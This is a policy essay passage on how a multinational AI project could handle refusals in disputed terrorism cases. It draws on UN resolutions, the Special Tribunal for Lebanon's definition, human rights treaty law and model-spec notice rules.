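Under Resolution 1373, a government that lists the fighters' group has to suppress the leaflet. The government that hosts the group's office can let people hand the leaflet out, because under its law the fighters aren't terrorists. Both can report to the committee that they comply. A joint project could copy this arrangement by running a different version of the model for each member, but it couldn't do so with one policy for all members.

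The Council came closer to a definition in October 2004, a month after hostage-takers seized a school in Beslan, Russia, and more than 330 people died. Resolution 1566 condemns criminal acts committed with intent to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, and with the purpose of terrorizing the public or coercing a government. The acts must also be offenses under the existing terrorism treaties, and no political or religious cause can justify them. The Council didn't call this a definition or order states to adopt it, but Martin Scheinin later built a model definition on it as the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism.

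Resolution 1566 doesn't settle the dispute over the bus, because it covers only acts that are offenses under the earlier treaties, and several of those treaties exclude armed forces. The fighters' supporters could therefore argue about the exclusion again.

A leaflet isn't an attack either, so a refusal policy would have to extend the wording to cover material promoting groups that commit such acts. The seven members that list the fighters' group would say that the attack on one bus is enough for the group to count. The government that hosts its office might answer that a few men carried out the attack and the group has since expelled them.

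### The Lebanon ruling

In February 2005 a truck bomb in Beirut killed the former prime minister Rafik Hariri and 21 other people. The Security Council set up a special tribunal to try the suspects under Lebanese law. Before deciding whether to confirm the first indictment, a judge sent the tribunal's appeals chamber 15 legal questions, including whether the tribunal should use international law in defining terrorism.

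In the Special Tribunal for Lebanon's *Interlocutory Decision on the Applicable Law* (2011), the five appeals judges held that customary international law contained a definition of terrorism, though the prosecution and the defense had both argued that it contained no settled one. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states consistently follow them as a matter of obligation. The judges found that the definition had "gradually emerged" from treaties, UN resolutions, national laws and court rulings. It requires a criminal act or the threat of one, an intent to spread fear or coerce an authority, and some element that crosses a border.

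The judges cited a 2002 case in which Canada's Supreme Court had to decide whether the word "terrorism" was too unclear to use in law. The government wanted to deport a man it accused of raising money for the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist army. The court borrowed the definition in the financing treaty, which Canada hadn't yet ratified, and wrote that it "catches the essence of what we understand by 'terrorism'". National courts can evidently work with a definition their governments are still arguing about at the UN.

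The tribunal's ruling is weakest on liberation struggles. A summary attached to the decision describes the states that still want an exception for such struggles as "very few". Yet the judges noted that 18 Arab states and territories, including Lebanon, had ratified a convention containing such an exception, and the OIC had been asking for another at the UN for years.

In *Legislating from a Radical Hague* (2011), Ben Saul, who later became the UN's special rapporteur, argued that the judges had misread or exaggerated every kind of evidence they used. States had passed many laws against terrorism, but the laws differed, and a government can ban something at home without believing that international law obliges it to. The judges had already listed an earlier book of his among the works they disagreed with. The criminal lawyer Kai Ambos was milder. He thought terrorism came close to being a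 true international crime but wasn't one yet, although its general elements could be inferred from the sources.

The definition also had little effect on the trial. The tribunal still applied Lebanese law and used international law mainly to read it more broadly, so that an attack with guns could count as terrorism. But Hariri's killers had used explosives, which the Lebanese code already listed. The tribunal convicted three men, none of them in custody, and closed at the end of 2023.

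The ruling doesn't resolve the case of the leaflet, because the judges found a settled rule only for times of peace and the fighters are in a war. But the project could set up its own panel of judges to hear members on both sides, decide whether the model should write the leaflet, and give reasons that labelers could apply to similar requests. The members who lost would probably make Saul's complaint, that judges had imposed a definition which governments had refused to accept. The panel would also need weeks or months, and until it ruled, the model would still have to respond to anyone who asked for the leaflet.

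### Human rights law as the standard

The Oversight Board wants AI companies to adopt policies for government demands that conflict with international human rights law. It relies on UN principles under which a company that faces conflicting requirements should look for ways to honor internationally recognized rights. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which has more than 170 parties. Article 19 protects freedom of expression, which a state may restrict only by law and only where necessary for purposes such as national security, public order or the rights of others.

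This standard resolves many disputes between states. Laws that punish people for criticizing the authorities are incompatible with the covenant, so a model that followed it would write a flyer against any president or king. It would also write the leaflet for the gay rights group's weekly meeting. All nine of MacAskill's founders are parties to the covenant and could reasonably be asked to accept those answers.

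The recruitment leaflet is harder. Article 19 lets states suppress incitement to violence, and the Oversight Board has found that Meta should remove posts that incite it. The project could therefore refuse the leaflet without breaching the standard, but Article 19 doesn't require it to. Article 20 does require states to ban "propaganda for war". But the UN committee that interprets the covenant wrote in 1983 that this ban doesn't cover advocacy of a people's right to self-determination in accordance with the UN Charter, and the fighters' supporters would cite that exception.

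In 2011 the same committee wrote that states should clearly define offenses such as encouraging or glorifying terrorism, so that these offenses don't restrict speech more than necessary. So a drafter who turned to human rights law to avoid defining terrorism would still be expected to define it.

Some likely members haven't accepted the whole covenant. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand also limited their acceptance of Article 20. India declared that the right of self-determination belongs only to peoples under foreign domination, not to a section of a nation, and Germany and the Netherlands objected. India's declaration would rule out a claim by separatists in Kashmir, which India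 regards as part of its nation, but Pakistan would say that Kashmiris are under foreign domination.

A project could still adopt the covenant as its own rule. The Oversight Board already applies it to Meta, even though companies can't join treaties. But Beijing would see the project's rule as a condition of membership that binds it to a text it has declined to ratify for 28 years.

### Telling the user what is missing

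The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec allows local law to change what a model writes, but requires the model to tell the user. The model must state what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself, and must identify anything it has added for legal reasons. The Oversight Board asks for a similar notice that names the country and the restriction, and that also covers restrictions arising from company policy or informal government pressure.

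Since 2015, websites have been able to show error code 451 to tell users that a page is blocked for legal reasons.

Under this rule, the model would refuse to write the leaflet in the seven countries that ban support for the group, and would mention the ban. It could write the leaflet in the other four. This resembles Resolution 1373, except that users can see where a law has changed the answer. The rule would work reasonably well for maps and political satire, where a government mostly cares about what its own public reads. It would work less well for recruitment, because the seven governments want to stop people from joining the fighters, and a recruiter can have the leaflet written across the border and carry it home.

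The rule also depends on a shared policy. OpenAI requires a notice only for omissions that go beyond the Model Spec's own limits. If the members' common policy already bans the leaflet, the model refuses it everywhere, regardless of national law. The members would still have to decide whether to ban the leaflet in the common policy or in national additions.

Some governments would dislike the notice itself, because it would show readers that information was being withheld. For example, a model's answer about Taiwan might include a notice in China that something had been left out for legal reasons.

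A notice is also useful only if it is true. A filter can record which law it applied, but a refusal that a model learned in training has no such record. When Gemini 3 Pro cited Thai law to researchers in Australia, they couldn't tell whether the law had actually caused the refusal. A project that wants accurate notices should probably train the main model only on the common policy and put national restrictions in filters.

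### Silence in a treaty and in a model

Each of these devices leaves some cases for governments and their courts to decide, and diplomats can tolerate that. The bombings treaty doesn't settle whether the fighters are armed forces. The question usually doesn't matter until police arrest one of them and another state asks for his extradition. A court then decides under its own country's law, perhaps years later, and a court elsewhere may decide the opposite.

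A model can't wait like this. Someone may ask for the leaflet on the day the model is released, and it has to respond somehow. If the policy bans "support for terrorism" without defining the phrase, the response depends on how labelers marked similar requests and on what the model learned from its training text. If members left the phrase vague to protect their own positions, they would in effect be leaving the decision to the people who label the data and train the model.

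OpenAI's view of its own document supports this argument. OpenAI writes that a specification "should sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". It also expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models grow more capable and act more independently. Besides writing a leaflet for the fighters, an AI agent could build their website, answer applicants and arrange travel, so a doubtful reading of one word would affect a whole recruitment campaign.

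The UN's counter-terrorism strategy is a similar, larger example of how governments that agree on a broad aim can leave a great deal of power with whoever carries it out. Respect for human rights is one of the strategy's four pillars, according to the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *United Nations Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*. But Kimari, Alexion and Homstad (2026) complain in *What's Next After U.N. Counterterrorism Review Failed to Deliver Reform?* that this year's review again left those protections weak and the UN's sprawling counter-terrorism system unchecked.

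A project might try to avoid this problem by giving the model a default for doubtful cases. The Model Spec of October 2025 says the model should do nothing when two of the Spec's highest-ranking rules conflict, but should assume good intentions and help when a request is ambiguous. Neither default is neutral, since refusing the leaflet would satisfy the seven members that list the group and writing it would satisfy the other four. But the members could at least vote openly on a default without first defining terrorism.

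The argument is strongest against a single model with one policy for everyone. If each member had its own version, a vague common text would leave the choice to governments, as Resolution 1373 did. The argument also assumes that members look only at the policy's wording, but they could ask to see the labelers' guidance or test the model with the leaflet before approving its release.

### Companies already release models on vague rules

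One could argue that rules with undefined terms work in practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ban support for terrorism or violent extremism without defining either, and hundreds of millions of people use their models. A joint project could release its model under similar rules and correct mistakes as they came up.

This shows that vague wording needn't delay a release, though staff at these companies still have to decide what the model refuses. People mostly accept that because a dissatisfied customer can use another model, but the governments in MacAskill's project couldn't switch so easily.

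The reply is more convincing for cases nobody has thought of. No policy can anticipate every armed group, and members could reasonably let trained staff handle new ones and review the results later. It is less convincing for the leaflet, because the eleven governments already know they disagree about this group. If they leave the wording vague, each is betting that the labelers will adopt its reading, or that nobody will notice for a while. A newspaper could test this on the first day by asking the AI for the leaflet and printing the response.

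### Can the model use its own judgment?

Others would trust the model's own judgment. Today's best models prove difficult theorems, so one might expect them to understand "terrorism" at least as well as a labeler does. In its constitution, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules fail in unforeseen situations.

A capable model could use judgment to work out that the user is a museum curator who wants a replica leaflet for an exhibition, or that the phone number belongs to a cell that is planning another bus bombing. In both cases the members would probably agree on the answer once they knew the facts. The same may be true of many requests that look contested, and for these a longer policy might work less well than judgment.

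Intelligence is less help when everyone has the facts, a point OpenAI makes about its own models. It can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, but it doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make between values. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, it would make all the decisions about what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate them. Current models' judgments also vary with the language of a question and the country it concerns, so members would have some reason to doubt that the model was impartial.

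Courts apply disputed words too, but judges hear both sides, and people can appeal. The Lebanon tribunal heard the prosecution and the defense and read outside briefs before it ruled, yet its decision was still controversial. When a user asks for the leaflet, the AI responds in seconds, and the governments that object to it have no chance to argue their case.

The members could still use the model's intelligence for the narrower job of predicting how each of the eleven governments would classify the leaflet. A strong model could probably do this, even for a group that none of them had listed yet. If it predicted seven classifications of "terrorist" and four of "not terrorist", it would still need a rule for whether to refuse. The members could supply one, such as refusing when six or more would object, but they would have to agree on the number and on who checks the predictions.
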